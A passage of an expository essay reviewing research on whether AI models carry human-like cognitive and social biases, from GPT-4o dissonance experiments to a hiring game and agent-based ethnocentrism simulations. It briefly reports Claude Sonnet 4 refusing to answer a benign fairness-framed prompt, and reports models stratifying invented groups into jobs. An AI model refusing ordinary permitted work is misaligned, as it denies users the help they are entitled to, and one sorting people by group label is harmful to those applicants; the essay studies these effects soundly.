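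Marin-Llobet and colleagues use biases of this second sort to reject the idea that models merely mirror their data. They point to models that prefer machine-written text and models that develop biases about invented groups. These examples show that cleaner data would not be enough. They also weaken the claim that the failures are human, because some of these failures seem to come from how developers build models.

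### GPT-4o and the essay about Putin

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. They often relieve it by changing the belief. In a standard experiment, a researcher nudges someone into writing an essay against their own opinion and then asks for their opinion again. The writer's opinion tends to shift towards the essay's position, especially if they felt free to refuse.

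Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested GPT-4o for cognitive dissonance by having it write essays for or against Vladimir Putin. When the model had apparently chosen to write a positive essay, it rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher than when it had chosen a negative one, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025). PsyPost's *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* adds that the ratings shifted even though the model was told not to base them on the essay. They shifted further when the model seemed to have a choice about which essay to write.

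Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that the model may simply be responding to the text in its context. They repeated the first experiment in three ways and added a condition in which the user supplied the essay. The ratings moved towards the essay's position regardless of who had written it. Dissonance could not arise from an essay the model did not write, so the basic effect does not require anything like it.

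But Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on choice, Lehr and colleagues' main evidence for a humanlike pattern. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it has feelings, and offer new data against the objection.

Imitation could also explain the choice effect. In human writing, someone who volunteers to praise a leader probably admires him more than someone ordered to. A model that predicts text well would continue the two cases differently, even with no opinion of its own to protect. Under either explanation, an essay that the model should have ignored changed its judgement. An agent that reads persuasive documents during its work could be swayed in the same way.

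### Pretraining or chatbot tuning

If models do take over human biases, developers need to know at which stage it happens. The best evidence points in two directions.

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been pretrained, the usual chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot showed strong omission bias and a strong lean towards "no". Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases probably come from tuning models for use as chatbots. Centaur also had extra training, so extra training does not always produce these biases, and what it rewards seems to matter.

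Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each on the example answers developers had used to tune it and on those used for the other model. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings.

Of the 32 biases measured, 30 were tested with a benchmark from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), which compares a model's answers to matched prompts. To test anchoring, for example, one prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, while the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74 percent. If the second prompt produces larger allocations, the irrelevant number has influenced the answer.

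Each tuned model thus had a list of 32 scores, and Itzhak and colleagues measured how far apart the lists were:

| What two models share | Average distance if they share it | Average distance if they do not | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 11% |
| The tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 4% |

The pretrained model mattered more than the tuning data, and versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other people showed the same pattern. But 11 percent is a modest reduction, and most of the variation between models remained however Itzhak and colleagues grouped them.

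OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the effect attributed to pretraining in this experiment could come from any difference between the starting models, including their design. The result therefore does not show that human text is the cause. And the tuning used example answers, not rewards based on raters' preferences, so the experiment did not test whether biased raters make models worse.

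Some of Itzhak and colleagues' own measurements suggest how both conclusions could be right. The certainty effect is the tendency to overvalue sure outcomes, and belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. A score of 0 means no bias, and a negative score means a bias opposite to the expected one:

| Bias | OLMo before tuning | OLMo after | T5 before tuning | T5 after |
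|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Before tuning, both models scored close to zero for bias. Afterwards they had clear biases, sometimes in opposite directions. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the tuning data, the certainty effect and the belief bias on valid arguments mostly kept the same direction in each model. So tuning may bring biases out, while the pretrained model influences which ones appear.

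Cheung and colleagues compared versions of one model, which can show that tuning makes a difference. Itzhak and colleagues compared models that had all been tuned, which can show what explains the differences between them. In both designs, untuned models are a problem because they often answer questions erratically, which can hide a bias. A direct test of whether models inherit human errors from their training data would pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text without those errors. Itzhak and colleagues say that pretraining models from scratch would have strengthened their case but cost too much.

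### When a bigger effect is not a stronger bias

Even a fair comparison between people and models can make a model look more biased than it is. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer inaction in some dilemma. A model that always gives the most common human answer will choose inaction 100 percent of the time, which is far from the human average even though most people would give the same answer.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses a formula that makes this problem precise. Let θ be the model's stance on a dilemma, from −1 to 1, as measured by asking for ratings instead of a yes or no. Let *m* be the push that the wording gives, and let *s* describe how gradually the answer changes with the stance. The chance of endorsing the action is then

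*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*))

with plus for the wording that favours the action and minus for the wording that disfavours it. Here is what happens with the same push of 0.1 each time:

| Stance θ | *s* | Endorsement with favourable wording | With unfavourable wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.05 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
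| 0.5 (in favour) | 0.5 | 77% | 69% | 8 points |
| 0.5 (in favour) | 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

A decisive model, with a small *s*, looks extremely biased on dilemmas where it is undecided and perfectly unbiased on the others. In Huang's data, *s* ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, so models differ widely in decisiveness. Some of the gap that Cheung and colleagues found between people and models may therefore reflect decisiveness. How much is unknown, because Huang did not fit the formula to people.

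The models appear to have a real preference for inaction, which decisiveness alone does not explain. In the problems about the common good, people chose altruistically about half the time, whether or not this required action. A model that only exaggerated the human majority on each problem would move towards 100 percent on some problems and towards 0 on others, so its average would stay near 50 percent. When altruism required no action, the models chose it 99.25 percent of the time.

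The distinction may not matter much to someone asking for advice, because if a small change of wording moves the answer by 76 points, the advice is unreliable whatever the cause.

### Do the biases shrink or grow in newer models?

Most of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. Cheung and colleagues tested models from 2024, and Itzhak and colleagues used small open models. Yechiam and Tarabeih published in 2026 but tested GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5.

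Dentella and colleagues write that more recent models show fewer cognitive biases, citing a 2023 paper by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski whose title says that humanlike reasoning errors emerged in language models but "disappeared in ChatGPT". This evidence is a fair objection to any claim that models must repeat human mistakes. But well-known puzzles appear in the training text along with their solutions, so a model can get them right without being any less biased on unfamiliar problems.

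Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that tuning reduces the biases a model states openly, but that hidden biases, which show only in its decisions, grow as models get larger. If so, a newer model could do better on the usual tests and still make less fair decisions.

Huang's study is the most direct test with 2026 models. It covered ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 settings, with different amounts of reasoning before the answer, using 1.35 million requests. The main comparison used 18 moral dilemmas. Huang varied the wording, the order of the options and the labels separately, because an ordinary yes-or-no question does not separate their effects. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers, and they concluded that earlier findings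 about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

All 23 settings showed at least one bias of this kind. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, a very strong pull towards "no". Most of this pull was towards the word itself, and the rest was towards the option printed last. Once Huang balanced out words, order and labels, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting things.

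GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, had nearly the opposite problem. Its overall lean without reasoning was only −0.08, so it would pass a simple test that swaps "approve" for "oppose". But it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, so it was too ready to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, a bias against the word "yes" can cancel out this pull. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern.

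Reasoning before answering helped, though unevenly. It moved the overall lean 0.70 closer to zero in Sonnet 4.5 and 0.28 closer in Claude Opus 5, and with maximum reasoning all of Opus 5's measured biases were small. In Luna, more reasoning reduced the pull towards the affirmative verdict from 0.42 to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost eliminated the effect of order but left the pull of the word. Asking for reasoning does not always produce it. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 5 did not reason in 99.1 percent of requests.

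Huang found no steady trend with release date or size, which counts against both the claim that these biases disappear as models improve and the claim that they get worse with every generation. But Huang tested how sensitive models are to the form of a question. The test did not compare models with people, or measure whether newer models still prefer inaction more than people do or still copy loss aversion. The claim that each generation is worse may still hold for some social biases, but it is too broad for cognitive biases in general.

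Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify them. In 97.5 percent of cases the model chose one course of action, and two classifying models agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers both scored. These decisions largely matched the stances from the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. So the models' stances on the dilemmas were fairly stable, and the yes-or-no format had distorted them. An agent that has to send only "yes" or "no" to another program will still have this problem unless its developers add a step where it first answers in its own words and that answer is then classified.

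## The case that every agent with limited resources is biased

A third view holds that even a machine that had never seen human data would make systematic errors, because its time, memory and data would be limited. On this view, many of the errors that psychologists record are side effects of using scarce resources well, and removing them would make an agent slower or less accurate.

### Simple rules and small samples

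The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that a rational strategy has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it (Lieder and Griffiths, *Resource-rational analysis*, 2020). He called this bounded rationality. For example, a woman selling her house might accept the first offer above a price she set in advance. She may miss a better offer, but she doesn't have to wait for every possible buyer.

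The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further and argued that simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones, as well as require less effort. One of his rules, called take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable clue that separates them and ignores the rest. Someone using it to guess which of two cities is larger might check whether only one is a capital and, if so, choose that one. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that this rule often predicted new cases at least as well as multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues. The advantage appears mainly when there are few examples to learn from, because a method that has to estimate many weights also fits chance patterns in its sample.

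A small calculation shows why ignoring data can help. A school inspector wants to know the average exam mark in each class but has time to read only two scripts per class. Marks within a class have a variance of 100, and the class averages themselves vary around 60 with a variance of 25. The inspector could average the scripts, ignore them and always answer 60, or mix the two:

| Rule | Average squared error with 2 scripts | With 20 scripts |
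|---|---|---|
| Average the scripts | 50 | 5 |
| Always answer 60 | 25 | 25 |
| Best mixture of the two | 16.7 | 4.2 |

With two scripts, answering 60 without reading anything beats averaging the scripts. The best mixture gives the scripts' average a weight of one third and 60 a weight of two thirds, but this mixture is biased against strong classes. A class whose true average is 70 will get an estimate of about 63 on average, however often the inspector repeats the exercise with two new scripts.

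Averaging the scripts avoids this bias but triples the squared error. Scarce data therefore do not strictly force an agent to be biased. The defensible claim is that the most accurate agent with limited data will usually be biased.

### Why learning needs a leaning

The inspector had to get the number 60 from somewhere, and every learner has a similar problem. Consider a program that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan from three yes-or-no facts about each. There are eight kinds of applicant, and the program has seen six of them. Each of the other two kinds might repay or not, so there are four possibilities, all of which fit the data. If the program treats these as equally likely, it gives each unseen kind a 50 percent chance of repaying and has learned nothing about either.

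To do better, it must favour some possibilities before it has evidence for them, for example by assuming that similar applicants behave alike. Machine-learning researchers call such a leaning an inductive bias. It differs from a cognitive bias because it improves predictions when it fits the world. If class averages do vary around 60, as the inspector assumes, no rule that uses the same two scripts has a smaller average squared error than the mixture. So the argument shows that every learner needs leanings, but not that every learner makes the errors described in psychology textbooks.

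### The best program a machine can run

Computer scientists have given these ideas a precise form. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, judge an agent's program against the other programs that the same machine could run. The best program is

*l*\* = the *l* in *L*(*M*) that maximises *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

where *L*(*M*) is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and *V* is the average score that the program earns on that machine in environment *E*. Thinking takes time, so a program that finds perfect moves too late scores badly. A program that meets this standard is bounded-optimal, even if many of its individual decisions are wrong.

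Russell and Subramanian claim that bounded optimality is desirable, that people can construct programs that provably have it, and that artificial intelligence can usefully be seen as the study of it. They leave open whether the last claim will hold up over time. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which they think may be more robust and easier to work with. Roughly, a program meets this standard if it can match the best rival program on hard enough problems when it runs on a machine that is faster than the rival's by some fixed factor.

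Chess programs show how limited computation can produce a systematic error that looks like short-termism. A program that searches exactly six moves ahead may find that it will lose its queen on the sixth. If sacrificing a pawn delays the loss until the seventh move, the program will sacrifice the pawn, because the loss of the queen then falls outside its search. Programmers call this the horizon effect. The program counts a loss on the sixth move as fully as a loss on the first, but it ignores everything after the sixth. Better programs search further when a capture is about to happen, which reduces the effect on the same hardware. The original error therefore came partly from the machine's limits and partly from poor programming.

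In a summary of his dissertation, Lieder (2020) applies the same standard to people. He redefines human rationality as using the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources, and calls this resource rationality. Lieder and Griffiths argue that models of this kind can reconcile people's most impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality. If they are right, a machine that copied human intelligence and had human limits would also reproduce some human biases.

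### An estimate that stops short

Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, shows how a bias can result from good use of time. Imagine an agent that starts at 100, while the best estimate its information supports is 40. Each step of thinking closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after *n* steps

error = 60 × 0.8ⁿ

The first step removes 12 units of error and the second removes 9.6. The twelfth removes about 1.03 and the thirteenth about 0.82. If a step costs as much as one unit of error, the twelfth is just worth taking and the thirteenth is not. The best agent of this kind stops at about 44, and cheaper steps bring it closer to 40:

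| Cost of a step | Steps taken | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.4 |

Cutting the resources that computation uses to a tenth removes about nine tenths of the bias, but some bias remains unless computation uses no resources at all. The error is also toward the starting number, although that number carries no information. If the agent starts at 0 and takes 12 steps, it stops at about 37 instead of 44.

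This depends on the agent not knowing how much of the gap each step closes. If it knew that each step closes a fifth, it could take one step, see that it had moved 12 units, multiply by five to get the full gap of 60, and go straight to 40. A better method can therefore remove a bias that seemed to be an unavoidable result of limited time.

### Four invented groups and forty jobs

Scarce data can also lead an agent to treat groups unequally. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (2021), Bai, Fiske and Griffiths proposed that people can form false stereotypes by exploring in a way that makes sense at each step. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested language models on a hiring game from this line of research.

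The model acts as a consultant to the mayor of a fictional city whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it is given one vacancy and four applicants, one from each group, and chooses one applicant. It is then told whether that person suited the job, and it earns a point if they did. The 20 jobs fall into four classes according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors, for example, are in the class high on both, and janitors are in the class low on both. The model isn't told that every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job.

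Early luck can mislead a decision-maker here. Take an agent that begins by treating every success rate as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* hires, its estimate of a group's success rate is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

If an agent's first Aima doctor fails and its first Tufa doctor succeeds, it estimates the chance of success at 1/3 for the Aima, 2/3 for the Tufa and 1/2 for the two untried groups. An agent that always picks the group with the highest estimate will keep hiring Tufa doctors. As long as they mostly succeed, it never hires another Aima doctor, so it never learns that its estimate for the Aima was far too low. If it had overrated the Aima instead, it would have kept hiring them and soon corrected the mistake. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting what has already worked.

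Wu and colleagues measured the outcome with a stratification index. It is 2 minus the average entropy, in bits, of each group's spread over the four job classes. A group whose members all work in one class has an entropy of 0, and an evenly spread group has an entropy of 2. The index is therefore 2 if every group is confined to a single class and 0 if all are spread evenly. Random hiring scores about 0.25, because a few dozen hires rarely come out exactly even. The human figure comes from 200 people who had played the same game, and the figures for individual models from 30 games per setting:

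| Who did the hiring | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

In every model family, newer and larger models stratified more. When both answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku therefore scored about 0.22 or lower, roughly the level of random hiring. A model could score that low simply by ignoring the feedback, so the older models may have looked fair because they learned little from the outcomes. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results. These models are from 2025 or earlier, but Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports the same trend in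 the newest models tested, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, though it gives no separate scores for them.

Applicants with the same prospects get different jobs because of a label, which violates impartiality. This is not in-group favouritism, though, since the model belongs to none of the groups.

### Did the models learn the bias during the game?

The models probably formed most of their stereotypes during the games. A stereotype learned from training text should lead a model to give the same group the same jobs in every game. Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs changed between games, with 0 meaning no change, and got an average of 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people. When they used real ethnic labels and stereotyped jobs instead, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the groups into different jobs about as strongly, but the changes between games fell to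 between 0.14 and 0.30 because the models were largely reproducing associations from their training text.

One result from the invented groups fits less well. Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly, scored only 0.30 on change between games, so it gave the groups fairly similar jobs each time. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues had models fill 400 single vacancies without feedback. With 400 hires spread evenly over the groups, chance would produce a stratification score of only about 0.02. Most settings scored between 0.03 and 0.19, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.23. Wu and colleagues report that all these scores were below the random baseline of 0.25, but that baseline is for 40 hires. Some models may therefore have had weak associations with the invented names from the start, or a habit of picking one position in the list. These scores are still far below those at the end of the full games.

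### What reduced the stratification

Wu and colleagues tried changes to the model's settings, to the task and to the instructions:

| Change | Effect on the stratification index |
|---|---|
| Asking for reasoning before each answer | Small reductions in most models, often within chance |
| Making the choice of words more random | A clear reduction in only one of four models, Qwen, to 0.91 |
| Having the model assign jobs through a software tool | Still 1.11 for GPT-4o and 1.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
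| Replacing the jobs with refugee or army placements, without points | Still 1.13 and 1.26 on average |
| Cutting the success rate from 90 to 10 percent | GPT-4o came close to random assignment |
| Using success rates that GPT-4o considered realistic for each job | GPT-4o at 0.82, or 0.60 with reasoning |
| Adding each refugee's age and education | Lower by 0.70 on average |
| Adding each refugee's hair colour and tattoo shape | Lower by 0.42 on average |
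| Appealing to fairness or shared values | Some reductions, much smaller than with a bonus |
| Paying a bonus for variety | Below random assignment in almost all models |

The lower success rate mainly helps identify the cause. If the models had merely repeated their earlier choices, frequent failure would have made little difference. But GPT-4o spread its hires across groups when most of them failed, which suggests that it had stuck with a group because that group had succeeded.

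The effect of extra information is harder to interpret. The index measures only sorting by ethnic group, so a model that began to sort refugees by education instead would appear to have improved. Tattoo shape has no obvious bearing on how well someone settles in a city, yet adding it reduced the index too. Some of the unequal treatment may now be based on the added details instead of ethnicity.

There were three appeals to fairness. The first was a request that the model try to be fair, the second described the model as an assistant that values equality and fairness, and the third described the city as one that values diversity. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to respond to the second. In all three, the goal was still to make as many successful hires as possible.

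The bonus did change it. The prompt promised extra pay for variety, falling with each repeated hire from the same group in the same kind of job. Wu and colleagues calculated it as

bonus = 1 ÷ (1 + earlier hires from that group in that job class)

With ten vacancies in one class, hiring only from one group earns a bonus of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, while spreading the jobs as evenly as possible over the four groups earns about 6.7. The expected number of successes is nine either way, so with the bonus, rotating among the groups earns the most. Given this bonus, nearly all the models spread the jobs more evenly than a lottery would, and more evenly than people with the same bonus did, but Gemini remained biased.

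Wu and colleagues point out that the bonus can do harm where groups really differ in how well they suit particular jobs. When they built such differences into the game, the bonus penalised correct choices and so lowered the success rate. An employer often does not know whether such differences exist. Other ways of reducing bias, such as changing the training data, face a similar problem if the designer does not know which differences are real.

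The success of the bonus also suggests that the stratification was avoidable even with limited resources. In the original game, any strategy, including hiring by lottery, would have earned 36 points on average. A model had no evidence of this at the start, so it had some reason to favour groups that had done well. But its instructions gave it no reason to consider the groups it stopped hiring, and all the harm from its caution fell on them.

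### Different limits and different biases

Even if every agent with limited resources is biased, its biases may differ from human ones. A brain has a small working memory and gets tired, while an ordinary program can store millions of numbers exactly and compare all of them. Computers have other limits, such as how many moves ahead a chess program can search, and these can cause errors that no person would make. Knowing only that a machine's resources are limited, we can therefore predict little about which human biases it will have unless we also know how the machine is built.

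Some limits are easier to remove than others. Additional computation nearly eliminates the anchoring error, but thinking longer doesn't help the inspector with two scripts. More reasoning had mixed effects in Huang's tests of language models, and the reasoning models were among the most stratified in the hiring game.

A more basic objection is that any error can be called "optimal under constraints" if nobody measures the constraints independently. An agent that starts at 100 and stops after one step, at 88, is optimal if the effort of each step counts as much as 9.6 to 12 units of error. One that stops after eight steps, at 50, is optimal if each step counts as much as about 2 to 2.5 units. Every stopping point is optimal for some weight on effort. *Resource-rational analysis* starts from a related difficulty, that infinitely many mechanisms can produce any given observation. Assuming that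 people use their resources well rules out many of these mechanisms, but many become possible again if the researcher can choose the weight on effort freely.

A researcher can test this explanation by estimating the penalty for each step of thinking in one situation and using it to predict behaviour in another. If the penalty is one unit and the researcher doubles the reward for accuracy, the agent should take 15 steps instead of 12, and its error should fall from 4.1 to 2.1. If the error stays at 4.1, the penalty for thinking does not explain it. Such tests should be easier on machines than on people, because developers can measure and change how much computation a machine does.

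Wu and colleagues came close to a test of this sort. They gave each group a different success rate in each job class, from 75 to 90 percent, and afterwards asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was best at a given job. The models were right 26.3 percent of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2 percent after 80, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models cannot adapt their exploration when they have more time, but 80 rounds are too few to show this. Even telling 90 percent from 75 with reasonable confidence takes about 50 hires from each group in each job class, or 800 altogether, so an ideal explorer would also have been wrong most of the time. Better evidence of how well the models explored would be how often they went back to a group after an early failure, and whether they did so more often in the longer game.

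## The case that favouritism arises between agents whatever they were trained on

In the hiring game, the language model sorted people into groups but belonged to none of them. Agents that carry group labels themselves might also come to favour their own group simply by dealing with one another. People who hold this view rely on simulations, mostly of programs that never read any human text and so cannot have copied any favouritism from us.

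### Four colours on a grid

In 2006 the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a model of ethnocentrism, the tendency to favour one's own group at the expense of others. Its world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap round, so that every cell has four neighbours. A cell holds at most one agent, which never moves. Each agent has one of four visible tags, which we can think of as colours, and two inherited rules. One rule determines whether it helps neighbours of its own colour, and the other whether it helps neighbours of other colours. Together they give four strategies:

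| Strategy | Helps own colour | Helps other colours | Share of agents at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No | 75% |
| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Selfish | No | No | 8% |
| Traitorous | No | Yes | 2% |

The grid starts empty and the simulation runs for 2,000 cycles. In each cycle, a new agent with a random colour and random rules arrives in an empty cell. Every agent then has a 12 percent chance of reproducing, which falls by one percentage point for each neighbour it helps and rises by three for each neighbour that helps it. An agent reproduces by putting a copy of itself in an adjacent empty cell, and each inherited trait has a 0.5 percent chance of mutating. Finally, every agent has a 10 percent chance of dying. If the strategies made no difference, each would end up with about a quarter of the agents.

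Because copies appear next to their parents, the grid fills with patches of agents that share a colour and a strategy. Inside a patch, ethnocentrics and humanitarians do equally well, since both help all their neighbours. They differ where two patches of different colours meet. An agent on such a border might have three neighbours of its own colour, who exchange help with it, and one of the other colour. Its chance of reproducing then depends on the two patches:

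| Patches that meet | Chance in the first patch | Chance in the second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian and humanitarian | 20% | 20% |
| Ethnocentric and humanitarian | 21% | 17% |
| Ethnocentric and ethnocentric | 18% | 18% |

An agent gains one percentage point by refusing to help the stranger, whatever the stranger does, but both would do better if both helped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In later reruns of the model, humanitarians, who help everyone, kept up with ethnocentrics for about 300 cycles, until the grid was full and patches of different colours met more often. In worlds without ethnocentrics, humanitarians made up about 84 percent of the agents at the end, so they can compete with selfish agents.

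Doubling or halving the size of the grid, the number of colours or the amount an agent gives up by helping changed the final shares very little. But Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, found that the results are sensitive to the model's assumptions about geography. Hammond and Axelrod argued that favouritism helps agents sustain cooperation that self-interest would otherwise destroy, whereas Bausch found that more cooperation evolves when groups are left out of the model. Favouritism can therefore dominate the grid without being necessary for cooperation.

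### Prejudice as a discount on reputation

Hammond and Axelrod's agents have no information about a neighbour except its colour, and they cannot copy a successful stranger. *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) adds reputation and copying. Its 100 agents belong to five equal sub-populations, each with a fixed trait, and play a donation game 5,000 times per generation. In each game, an agent can give up some of its own payoff to give another agent a larger benefit. The recipient may never return the favour, but donating improves the donor's reputation, which runs from −5 to 5 and influences whether others help the donor later.

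The rule that came to dominate was to help anyone whose reputation is at least as good as one's own. Agents also have a level of prejudice α, from 0 to 1, by which they mark down outsiders:

perceived reputation = actual reputation × (1 − α)

Suppose a donor with a reputation of 3 meets an outsider with a reputation of 4. It would donate if it had no prejudice, but with α at 0.5 it counts the outsider's reputation as 2 and refuses. Its reputation in the wider population falls by a point because it refused a worthier agent. But the members of its own group share its trait and level of prejudice, so they apply the same discount and consider the refusal justified.

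The formula works as prejudice only against outsiders with good reputations. It makes outsiders with bad reputations look better, for example by raising a reputation of −4 to −2. This probably matters little here, because cooperation spread quickly, so most reputations should have been positive.

After each generation, some agents copy another agent's strategy in place of their own, and they are most likely to copy the most successful strategies. Each part of the strategy also has a 1 percent chance of mutating. In the main experiment, all agents began without prejudice. Within 10,000 generations prejudice had spread widely, and agents mostly played with and copied members of their own group.

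Whitaker and colleagues explain that prejudice arises by mutation and then benefits the prejudiced agent, which wastes fewer donations on outsiders who may give nothing back. As prejudiced groups spread, unprejudiced agents lose more by helping them, just as humanitarians do at the borders of the grid. Cooperation also grew, but mainly within groups, and agents missed donations they could have received from outsiders.

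When Whitaker and colleagues set the amount of contact themselves, copying from the whole population increased cooperation and reduced prejudice, while more play within groups increased both cooperation and prejudice. Having more sub-populations also hinders prejudice, probably because it leaves unprejudiced agents more partners. Suppose 100 agents are split into two equal sub-populations and one turns prejudiced. The 50 unprejudiced agents then have no outsiders who will return their help. If the 100 are split into ten sub-populations instead, the 90 unprejudiced agents can still help one another across group lines, while the 10 prejudiced agents have only each other. Having more sub-populations helps only if agents deal with outsiders often enough to benefit from them.

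Other models produce favouritism by limiting what agents know about outsiders. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, let agents share information about reputations only within their group. In *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019), agents see outsiders as more alike than they are. An agent that sees ten outsiders as alike has a reason to refuse all ten after one of them cheats it, but when a member of its own group cheats, only that member's reputation suffers. Nakamura and Masuda point out that favouritism is not easily stable under evolution, which is why modellers have had to look for something that sustains it.

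### Red and blue learners

The agents in these models inherit or copy a ready-made rule for treating outsiders, whereas a reinforcement learning agent adjusts its own neural network to earn more reward. In 2023 The Varsity, a student newspaper at the University of Toronto, reported on a talk by the psychologist William Cunningham and the DeepMind researcher Joel Leibo, who had found in-group bias in agents that learned from reward alone. Cunningham and Leibo published the full study with Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues in 2025 as *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*.

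The study used eight red and eight blue agents, each with its own network. The networks started with random settings and received only the pixels around the agent and a count of what it carried. The agents collected three kinds of resource, and when two agents interacted, their reward depended on how well their collections matched. The program multiplied the two agents' amounts of each resource and added the results. Two agents that each carried four units of a single resource would score 16 if it was the same resource and nothing if it was not. An agent's colour had no effect on the reward.

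Agents played about half their games only with agents of their own colour. The other half were mixed, usually with six agents of one colour and two of the other, so overall only about 21 percent of the players an agent met were of the other colour. To measure bias, Köster and colleagues let a copy of an agent, with its learning turned off, choose between a motionless red agent and a motionless blue one.

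Red agents preferred red and blue agents preferred blue. They had no self-esteem to protect, which is the motive Tajfel and Turner proposed for people, and the choice did not affect their reward. Köster and colleagues attribute the preference to familiarity: agents had more rewarding encounters with their own colour, so they learned sooner that it was worth approaching. Several changes to the game support this:

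| Change | Effect on the bias |
|---|---|
| No contact with the other colour | Largest possible bias |
| More of the other colour in the mixed games | Smaller bias |
| Two similar shades of purple instead of red and blue | Smaller bias |
| A wall through which the colours could see each other but not interact | Very large bias |
| A layout that brought together mainly agents of different colours | No bias, unless the "mixed" games had only one colour |

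In another version, every agent had a pixel that identified it, and one agent of each colour was a worse partner because it left the other agent frozen for longer. When the extra delay was moderate, agents learned to avoid the bad partner of their own colour better than the bad partner of the other colour. In runs where this difference was larger, the colour bias was usually larger too, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.58 across two sets of 13 runs. This fits the idea that agents avoid a whole group because of one bad member they cannot pick out, although there were too few runs to tell which caused which.

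The bias faded once agents had enough experience of the other colour. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they had created ideal conditions for this, since agents could not avoid each other permanently and both colours were equally rewarding. In the hiring game, by contrast, a model could stop hiring from a group permanently, so its mistake would never be corrected. Even unbiased agents can end up segregated. When Köster and colleagues placed an agent with equal experience of both colours among biased ones, it interacted more with its own colour because the others' behaviour limited its opportunities.

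Colour carried no information in these games. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) studied the case where a visible trait is correlated with a partner's suitability, and found that learning agents began to choose partners by the trait. Such habits can also outlast the agents that formed them. Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, found that the need to coordinate sustains stereotypes among reinforcement learners.

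### Learning what to think and whom to trust

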